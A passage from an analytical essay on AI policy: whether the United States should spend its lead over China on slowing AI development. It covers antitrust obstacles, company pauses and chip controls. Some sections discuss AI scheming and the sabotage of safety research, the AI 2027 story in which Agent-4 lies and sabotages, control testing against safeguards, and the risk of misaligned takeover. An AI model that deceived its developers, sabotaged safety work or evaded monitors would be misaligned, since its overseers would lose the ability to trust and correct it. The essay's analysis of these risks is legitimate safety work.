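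| Afterwards, if China speeds up seven months later | 7 months | 28 | 7 |
| Afterwards, if China speeds up the same day | 1.75 months | 7 | 1.75 |

Waiting yields between a quarter and four times as much safety work, and the actual figure is probably somewhere between those extremes. Chinese developers can already use American models for some of their research, as Alibaba did with Claude, but American companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months. AI researchers also need chips to run on, so a Chinese developer with a stolen model would still run fewer copies of it. That makes chip controls more valuable in the fast period than they are now.

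### The case for waiting

Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 but supports one now, partly because researchers can learn much more from today's models. Taken alone, that is also a reason to wait longer, since they should learn even more from a 2028 model. He favors acting now because he thinks dangerous agent swarms may be only months away.

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan, published in July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that a slowdown can come too early. If researchers had stopped to study safety before the transformer was invented, most of their findings would not have applied to the new models.

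By the same post's guess, solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Research would have to run at 200 times human speed to fit even one century of that progress into a six-month halt. A lead of a few months would then be far too short for human researchers, and would be enough only if AI systems did nearly all of the work.

Waiting makes sense only up to a point. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes pausing AI development when models reach the level of top human experts. These models could contribute tens of billions of researcher-years to alignment, and developers could still keep them in guarded data centres and monitor everything they did. Alexander does not think such precautions would contain a superintelligence.

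Waiting might also make a slowdown easier to agree on, since clearer signs of danger could persuade more people, as the attack on Hugging Face helped to persuade Amodei. A government that slows down too soon may use up its lead and the public's patience before the dangerous models appear. An early slowdown may also make the next stage more dangerous, because the chips that companies buy during a halt make AI improve faster once the halt ends, leaving less time to notice problems. The co-author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

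Some safety measures use extra chips instead of months of delay. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it. Future models might reason more efficiently in a form that nobody can read. A developer could keep the readable design and make up for its inefficiency with extra compute, which the co-author calls paying a "safety tax". If readable reasoning took twice as much compute, an American developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute would still have an effective advantage of 1.75 to 1. The post describes a deal in which both countries accept this tax, but a large enough compute lead would let the United States accept it alone.

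### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and another co-author of AI 2040, matches strategies to the political will and time available. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the versions in AI 2040, including an indefinite halt.

| Plan | What it requires | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | A verified agreement between the United States and China | About ten years |
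| B | An American government willing to sabotage Chinese AI projects | As long as the sabotage keeps China behind |
| C | A leading developer willing to use up some of its lead | 1 to 12 months |
| D | Nothing, since developers race at full speed | Very little |
| S | A willingness to stop indefinitely | No fixed limit |

Spending the current American lead is a form of Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's technical advice for that situation. The plan also fits a government that will regulate AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. The lead of 1 to 12 months is measured against the nearest competitor of any nationality, so a company seven months ahead of China may have only a month or two to spend if an American rival is close behind.

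Greenblatt and Larsen would spend most of the lead late. Their preparation phase lasts until AI makes AI researchers about three times as fast. After that, the company puts more effort into controlling its models and getting useful safety work out of them. It stops making them generally more capable once they could automate both AI research and continuing safety work if they were trustworthy. It uses the pause to make them trustworthy before letting them manage the research. Even then, it should keep some of its lead so that the AI systems have time to build their successors carefully.

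They stop at that level because they doubt that smarter models would speed up safety work much further. People would have to understand and check the results before relying on them, which would limit how fast the work could go. This weakens the case for waiting, because safety work would then speed up less than research on new capabilities.

Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down earlier in some cases. A developer with an unusually long lead has time to do so, and one that is losing control of its models may have to. They also consider a case in which Chinese progress comes mainly from leaked American models and methods. American developers could then slow to the speed China would reach without those leaks and lose almost none of their lead. By the earlier estimates, American work accounts for perhaps half of Chinese progress, so slowing down early would still shrink the lead, but by less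 than it seems.

Plan C offers little safety even when a company follows it. According to the roadmap, the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, AI that does not share its developers' aims. A lead of 1 to 12 months is better than none, but Greenblatt and Larsen do not think it is enough to make superintelligence safe.

### The case for acting early

Saving the lead for later is useful only if it still exists then. Chinese chip production is unlikely to erase it before 2030, but theft could do so very quickly. Parrack argues that pacing would give American companies time to improve their security, probably with government help.

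A simple calculation shows how much this risk matters. Suppose a month saved for the fast period is worth m times as much as a month spent now, and p is the chance that the United States loses its lead first. Saving the month is better if

(1 − p) × m > 1.

If late months are worth four times as much as early ones, saving the lead is better unless the chance of losing it is above 75%. If AI does not speed up safety work at all, late months are worth the same as early ones, and any chance of losing the lead is a reason to spend it now.

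Much of the work that protects the public happens at human speed. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face about six weeks after it happened. If AI progressed four times as fast as it does today, models would improve in those six weeks as much as they now do in five and a half months. The Senate went ten months without passing the House's bill on rented chips, and a delay that long would then equal more than three years of progress at today's speed. If legislators start writing rules only when the fast period begins, they may not finish before it ends.

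The evidence of danger might not get clearer either. A more capable model may be better at scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Such a model would try to avoid being caught and studied. It might also sabotage the safety research that developers had saved their lead for, and the roadmap ranks this as the second most important threat to guard against. Late months are so valuable because of the AI labour available then, so they would be worth less if developers couldn't trust that labour.

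A government could spend a little of the lead now on work that people have to do, such as securing the companies, setting up evaluators and writing the rules, and save most of it for the period when AI can speed up alignment research. The early work would make theft less likely, which would protect the rest of the lead. The arguments favor this split over using the whole lead at once, although nobody can predict exactly when that period will begin.

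### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story in which an American company spends its lead very late. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of progress on better methods every week, so two months cover almost nine years of such progress at the old pace. Circumstantial evidence suggests that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

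The company then stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. The researchers question separate copies of the model about its past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. After shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

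The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's entire lead, and by December DeepCent's models are about as capable as its own. OpenBrain recovers because of its advantage in chips, after the president has five American competitors sell it most of their compute. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. In January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, that matches Agent-4. By February its next model makes research 200 times as fast, while DeepCent's makes it 150 times as fast.

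The story illustrates how a lead in compute could restore a lost lead in models, but it is not evidence that this would work. In the ending written first, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. The slowdown was added later as a more hopeful ending, with a note that it was not a recommendation. OpenBrain also gets help that a real company might not. Its 5 to 1 advantage is larger than Parrack's estimate of 3.5 to 1, and exists only because the government merges the leading companies. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by 25%, and later by 40%.

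The story's most doubtful assumption is that OpenBrain solves alignment, at least for Safer-2, about three months after the vote. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

### What would the months buy?

Researchers would use the time partly to improve what they call control, preventing a model from doing harm even if it has harmful goals. They let a model try to defeat the company's safeguards and fix the weaknesses it finds. Control is comparatively easy to test because it depends on a model's abilities, which are easier to measure than its goals. Under Kokotajlo's plan, independently trained AI systems would monitor one another while teams of testers kept attacking the defences.

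Alignment research tries to change a model's goals. One method is to deliberately train a model to deceive and then see which techniques detect or remove the deception. But deception trained this way may differ from deception a model develops by itself, so a technique that works on the first kind could fail on the second. Interpretability research might help, since it examines a model's internal workings and doesn't have to rely on its behaviour.

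Evaluators need time to build better tests. A developer can improve a model by training it on tests of good behaviour, but the model may learn only to pass them. Greenblatt and Larsen would keep some tests out of training and use them to check whether the good behaviour carries over to new situations. They think building the tests may be most of the difficulty. Security work has to prevent tampering with models' training as well as theft of the models, because an intruder who changed a model's aims might do more damage than one who copied it.

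It is much harder to say how far these months would reduce the risk. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could reduce it greatly is a judgement, not a measurement. The co-author who wrote about Plan A's insights gives rough odds of a great future under three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown, managed well | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown using only strict compute caps, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
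| No slowdown | 20% |

By these numbers, managing the slowdown well adds 45 percentage points, more than the 30 points gained from having a slowdown at all. But the numbers are one person's guesses, and that person helped write the plan with the highest score. They also apply to a slowdown at least 13 times as long as the measured American lead in models. The post gives no figure for a slowdown of a few months.

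OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model because of safety concerns. This small real-world example supports longer testing, which would use up little of the lead. It is much weaker evidence on whether six months of alignment research would make a far more powerful model safe.

Kokotajlo himself doesn't expect researchers to solve these problems in time. His preferred plan would let the pause continue for as long as alignment remained unsolved. But a pause that depends on the American lead has to end when the lead runs out, whether or not the research is finished.

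## Would the lead actually be used for caution?

American developers have so far used their lead over China mainly to compete with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 for safety reasons, but for weeks rather than the months that a national lead might allow. The lead is national, but each company decides for itself whether to slow down, and its closest competitor is usually another American company.

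### The nearest rival is American

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Suppose company A is seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer and two months ahead of company B, which is also American. If A alone halts for six months, B overtakes it after two months and ends up four months ahead. The US lead over China shrinks only from seven months to five, because B keeps going. But the gain in safety is also small, because B reaches any dangerous level of capability only two months after A would have.

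Anthropic has made the same point about itself, conceding that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to deliberate. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this and recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow.

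Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies after the attack on Hugging Face. That same week, more than 1,200 of their employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow all the companies at once, in case that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included leaders of competing companies, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

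### How a leader chooses its level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the dilemma. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

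A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a working AI first, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be as safe as it likes until the runner-up would rather overtake it. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also what it could then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two are equal when

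s = Δ ÷ e,

and this is the level of safety the leader chooses, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could win by dropping its safety to 0.2, which would have an expected value of 0.2. Staying behind gives it a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.4, which has the same expected value, so it has no reason to overtake. Doubling the lead to 0.6 would let the leader be completely safe.

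The lead in this formula is the lead over the closest rival. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.6 behind the leader and an American one is 0.1 behind, with enmity of 0.6 towards both. If the Chinese developer were the only rival, the leader could be completely safe, but the American one lowers the leader's safety level to 0.17. A longer lead over China would not raise it. American companies may mind one another's success less than China's, a difference the original model doesn't include. If enmity between the two American companies were only 0.2, the leader's safety level could rise to 0.5, still limited by its American rival.

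The model also assumes much of what is in dispute. In it, a working AI is worth the same to the winner whether it wins narrowly or easily, so the leader gains nothing from winning by more and uses as much of its lead for safety as its rivals allow. A real company can turn a wider margin into customers and revenue. The formula therefore gives the most caution a lead permits, and a company may choose less.

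The chance of a disaster also depends on what the teams know about one another. The next table gives that chance when enmity is 1 and each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how it is doing has no particular reason to panic. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks to compensate. If they know everyone's, even a strong leader takes risks when a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners helps a team a lot. AI companies can hardly go back to not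 knowing how they compare, because customers and testers compare their models within days of release. The number of teams is easier to change, and going from two to five makes the race much more dangerous in this example.

### A law that binds every American company

A law that slowed all American companies equally would make them behave more like one team. The leader's safety would then depend on its lead over China. In the example with an American rival 0.1 behind, the leader's safety could rise from 0.17 to 1.

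*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors and pace the frontier directly. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that regulators could block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low, agrees with these last two provisions.

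On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposal for a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News' Chinese edition, in *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei is clearer about enforcement, but he leaves regulators to decide which companies are close enough to the frontier for the law to apply. That decision would determine whether the law burdens start-ups and developers of open models.

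Critics suspect both companies of writing rules to suit themselves. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its main lobbyists promised changes, including on whether federal law would override state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that companies capture regulators this way. He thinks capture happens slowly and in private, and that business loses influence when an issue becomes politically prominent. In any case, Congress has passed no such law, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

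### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Without a law, the companies could agree among themselves to pause, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering its purpose. A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors promise to stop developing and selling products.

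Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how companies organise a pause. If each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The promises, notification, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective are also the evidence a court would use to find an illegal agreement.

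Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued that bidding on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because they increase output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly and could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect, instead of presenting the slowdown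 as the goal. Even joint standards can be illegal if companies agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on cleaner exhausts and then agreeing to do no more than the law required.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Customers sued before any exemption was granted. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made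 illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

Officials are more open to narrower cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier company with a concrete concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this approach doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. As late as mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

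Antitrust law does little to stop a company from delaying its own models, but it makes a long delay much harder, because a company acting alone can wait without falling behind only until its American competitors catch up.

### What embedded evaluators can add

Even a lawful agreement would fail if companies suspected one another of cheating. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the main way to verify promises about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with few restrictions. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

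Evaluators can tell one company that another is keeping its word, so neither has to reveal its secrets to a competitor. But they cannot make a company slow down. Their reports could also speed up the race if they revealed that a rival was closer than expected, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests. Reports on whether companies follow their safety commitments would carry less of this risk than reports on what their newest models can do.

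### When a wider gap with China is more dangerous

Even if a law bound all American companies, the race with China would remain. A longer lead would let the United States be more careful, but it could also make China more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when this happens.

The model has two states racing to use a risky technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and, in every period, some chance of reaching the next. At any time, it can use the technology or wait until it knows more. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if the other state wins, where e is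 the enmity between them and is less than 1.

A single decision, simplified from the model, shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose the state that is behind expects to lose unless it gambles on a version it doesn't fully understand. The gamble wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing happens and the state loses anyway. Waiting costs e, and gambling costs d + (1 − w − d) × e on average. The gamble is worth taking if

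e > d ÷ (w + d).

| Position of the second state | Chance of winning by gambling | Chance of disaster | Gambles if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 5% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Behind but capable | 30% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Level with its rival | 30% | 20% | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that a state level with its rival would win half the time by waiting, so it has less reason to gamble. If enmity is 0.6, only a state that is behind but capable takes the risk. Pulling slightly ahead of an equal rival would then make a disaster more likely, but pulling so far ahead that the rival had no real chance would make it less likely.

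At lower levels of enmity, a wider gap is usually safer. Stafford and colleagues find that a moderately hostile state doesn't use the risky technology while it is behind but may after catching up, when it can build a more powerful version. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that a longer known lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one, because in its model only the winner can cause a disaster.

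By this standard, Chinese developers four to nine months behind look more like capable rivals than hopeless ones. If the two governments see the race as decisive and are very hostile to each other, widening the gap by a few months could make China less careful without making it give up. This result depends heavily on how hostile they are, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that the first to succeed wins everything. A Chinese company that only wanted to sell a good model would have much less reason to take risks with safety.

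Safety research can backfire in the same way. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states use the most powerful versions they can build if the chance of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20% the leader can as well. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because it would tempt both states to use their most powerful versions. Large improvements in safety still help, but small ones can do harm if they make a technology seem just safe enough to use.

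### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic acknowledges the pressure from competitors in its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

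Both companies then stopped some of their work without waiting for their competitors.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | Until it had better safeguards |
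| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August and September pauses all followed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their limits. Altman told an interviewer that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but outsiders can't check that claim. By early November OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates in its highest category of cyber risk.

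Anthropic's November delay is different, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company decided that its next model needed better alignment and protection against theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pretraining would wait until at least January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

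The six-week delay is 15% to 35% of a four-to-nine-month lead. Amodei's 2025 example used a quarter of the lead, so the delay is about the right size. But it mostly weakens Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI and other American companies.

The government has asked AI companies for very little. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could catch dangerous conduct, but none limits how fast a company develops its models. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

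### Does a longer lead make companies more careful?

One reading of this record is that companies have used the lead to develop AI faster. The American lead was longest in 2024, at 14 months. No company used that time to pause, although the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause the year before. Companies began to delay their models in 2026, when the lead was much shorter. If a longer lead made companies more careful, the delays should have come in 2024.

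Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to study. That is a good reason for having waited, but it also means that when Anthropic slowed down didn't depend on its lead. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although a leading company can push others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that by trying to stay in front, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race too, and that it could set an example from second place.

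The other reading is that companies accept delay once they can see the harm. This fits 2026 better, because most of the pauses followed incidents. It is less reassuring about dangers that come without warning. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company will delay before it sees harm.

The delays may also have hurt the companies less than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the same few months, so neither fell behind the other for long. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public on 19 November, rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower race suits the companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last.

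The record gives reason to expect short delays after a frightening incident, and perhaps before one, but not to expect a company to wait six months while an American competitor overtakes it. A longer lead over China would weaken the main objection to a law that made all American companies wait, but it wouldn't by itself make any of them wait. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its safety work isn't far enough along in January. If it does so while OpenAI is training at full speed, it will be giving up much more for caution than either company has so far.

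## Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement with China?

The United States could use its lead to slow down alone, or to bargain with China for a joint slowdown. A joint slowdown could last much longer than the four to nine months the lead allows, because neither country would fall behind. Supporters of the chip controls think the controls make such an agreement more likely, and critics think they make it less likely. By December 2026 the controls had not stopped the two governments from discussing AI, but the talks had not produced any limit on its development.

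### The controls as a bargaining chip

Supporters of the controls argue that China will accept limits only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. If Washington first let Chinese developers have as many chips as American developers have, Beijing would have a good chance of winning and less reason to sign anything. Supporters therefore want the United States to lift the controls as part of an agreement, not before it, just as countries give up weapons under an arms treaty. They add that the controls have already damaged relations, and that Beijing would not forget four years of restrictions even if they ended tomorrow.

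Amodei proposed something similar in a late 2024 essay, which The Cairo Review quotes. A coalition of democracies would keep chips from its adversaries and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. The adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". That bargain required them to give up competing with democracies, so it was closer to a surrender than to a joint slowdown.

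A simple calculation shows when leverage helps. It uses the payoffs from the model by Armstrong and colleagues: 1 for winning, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for losing, where e is enmity. If d is the chance of disaster and q is a country's chance of winning when there is no disaster, racing is worth

(1 − d) × (1 − e × (1 − q)).

Suppose enmity is 0.6 and a race ends in disaster 30% of the time. An agreement reduces that risk to 10% and gives each country an even chance of coming out ahead.

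| China's chance of winning a race | Value of racing to China | Value of racing to the US | Value of the agreement to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

As supporters of the controls say, China gains more by signing the further behind it is. But the United States gains less as its lead grows, and in the last row it would rather race than accept equal terms. A very long lead could therefore prevent an equal agreement.

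Leverage from chip controls matters most if Chinese leaders think a race is no more dangerous than the agreement. In that case, they gain nothing by signing if they have an even chance of winning the race. If their chance is only 20%, racing is worth 0.47 to them and the agreement is still worth 0.63, so they should sign. That holds only if the agreement gives China an even chance, which would probably mean lifting the controls. If the controls stayed in place, these leaders would have no reason to sign.

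The current US lead may also be too small to persuade Beijing that it is losing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

### Why Beijing distrusts American calls for restraint

An agreement needs both trust and leverage, and critics of the controls think trust is much scarcer. They argue that the United States has other ways to pressure China, but that each new restriction makes American promises less believable. They also think lifting the controls would restore some of the lost trust, even if not all of it.

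The controls hindered talks between American and Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024 on the dangers of AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, both governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The controls had been in force for two years by then, so they did not rule out a narrow agreement.

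Amodei's September 2026 essay met the same suspicion. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wants to cooperate with China on pacing while cutting off its chips and widening the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

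The ministry treated a chief executive's essay as American policy, although Trump had rejected the slowdown. It also has an obvious interest in ending the controls. But Xiang's objection is reasonable. Amodei makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps and wants to restrict China's chips in the meantime. He doesn't say which limits on Chinese AI would end which restrictions, so Chinese officials could easily conclude that he is asking them to accept a permanent disadvantage.

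The US government hasn't said it would lift its chip controls if China slowed its AI development. According to the Cairo Review, Washington has justified the controls mainly by the risk that China's military would use the chips. Some advocates of a joint pause would have the United States first propose rules for both countries and impose controls only if China refused, much as Western countries sanctioned Russia in response to its invasion of Ukraine. China would then know how to get the controls lifted.

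In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says he thinks tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments come to rely on chips that can help verify how a data centre uses them. The United States could build verification features into Nvidia's chips, but it could not easily add them to Huawei's. If the controls move Chinese developers to Chinese chips, inspectors may lose one way of checking an agreement. Ding accepts that the controls might still be justified, but he asks Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback. He also doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer.

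The Cairo Review goes further and claims that American policy has "blocked" an international system for AI safety. No set of rules can work worldwide without China, and American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend AI safety conferences. The essay recommends talks between the two governments about highly capable AI, and Chinese membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. To build confidence, the United States could relax some controls, for example on chips used for inference.

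The United States has since allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, but neither decision visibly made Beijing more willing to limit AI. Washington didn't present the sales as a step towards a safety agreement, though, so they are a poor test of whether such a gesture could work.

### Retaliation and self-sufficiency

China can retaliate against the chip controls because it dominates the supply of rare earths and other minerals that foreign factories need. The Cairo Review lists Chinese bans on some of these materials among the harms the controls had caused by May 2025. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs that spring, so the controls were probably not the only cause. Shortages were still on the agenda at the September 2026 summit, where the two sides were working to return shipments to suitable levels, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site.

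The US Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips on 16 November, and Beijing responded within a day. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it contradicted what the two countries had agreed (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The timing gives the threat of countermeasures some weight, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, about a month before foreign data centres need licences to keep renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

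The other criticism of the controls is that they pushed China to make its own chips. According to The Cairo Review, even Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, more or less admits that they sped up Chinese technology. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as a "fast follow" that allows about ten years to catch up with American chip production.

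The controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers but deprived Chinese factories of the best machines and memory. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former Biden official who later worked for Anthropic, argues that the AI race would be much tighter if China had the chips to go with its talent and energy. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thinks the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would be ahead of Intel by now without the controls. Both men support the controls, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. However, SMIC's reliance on older machines fits their account.

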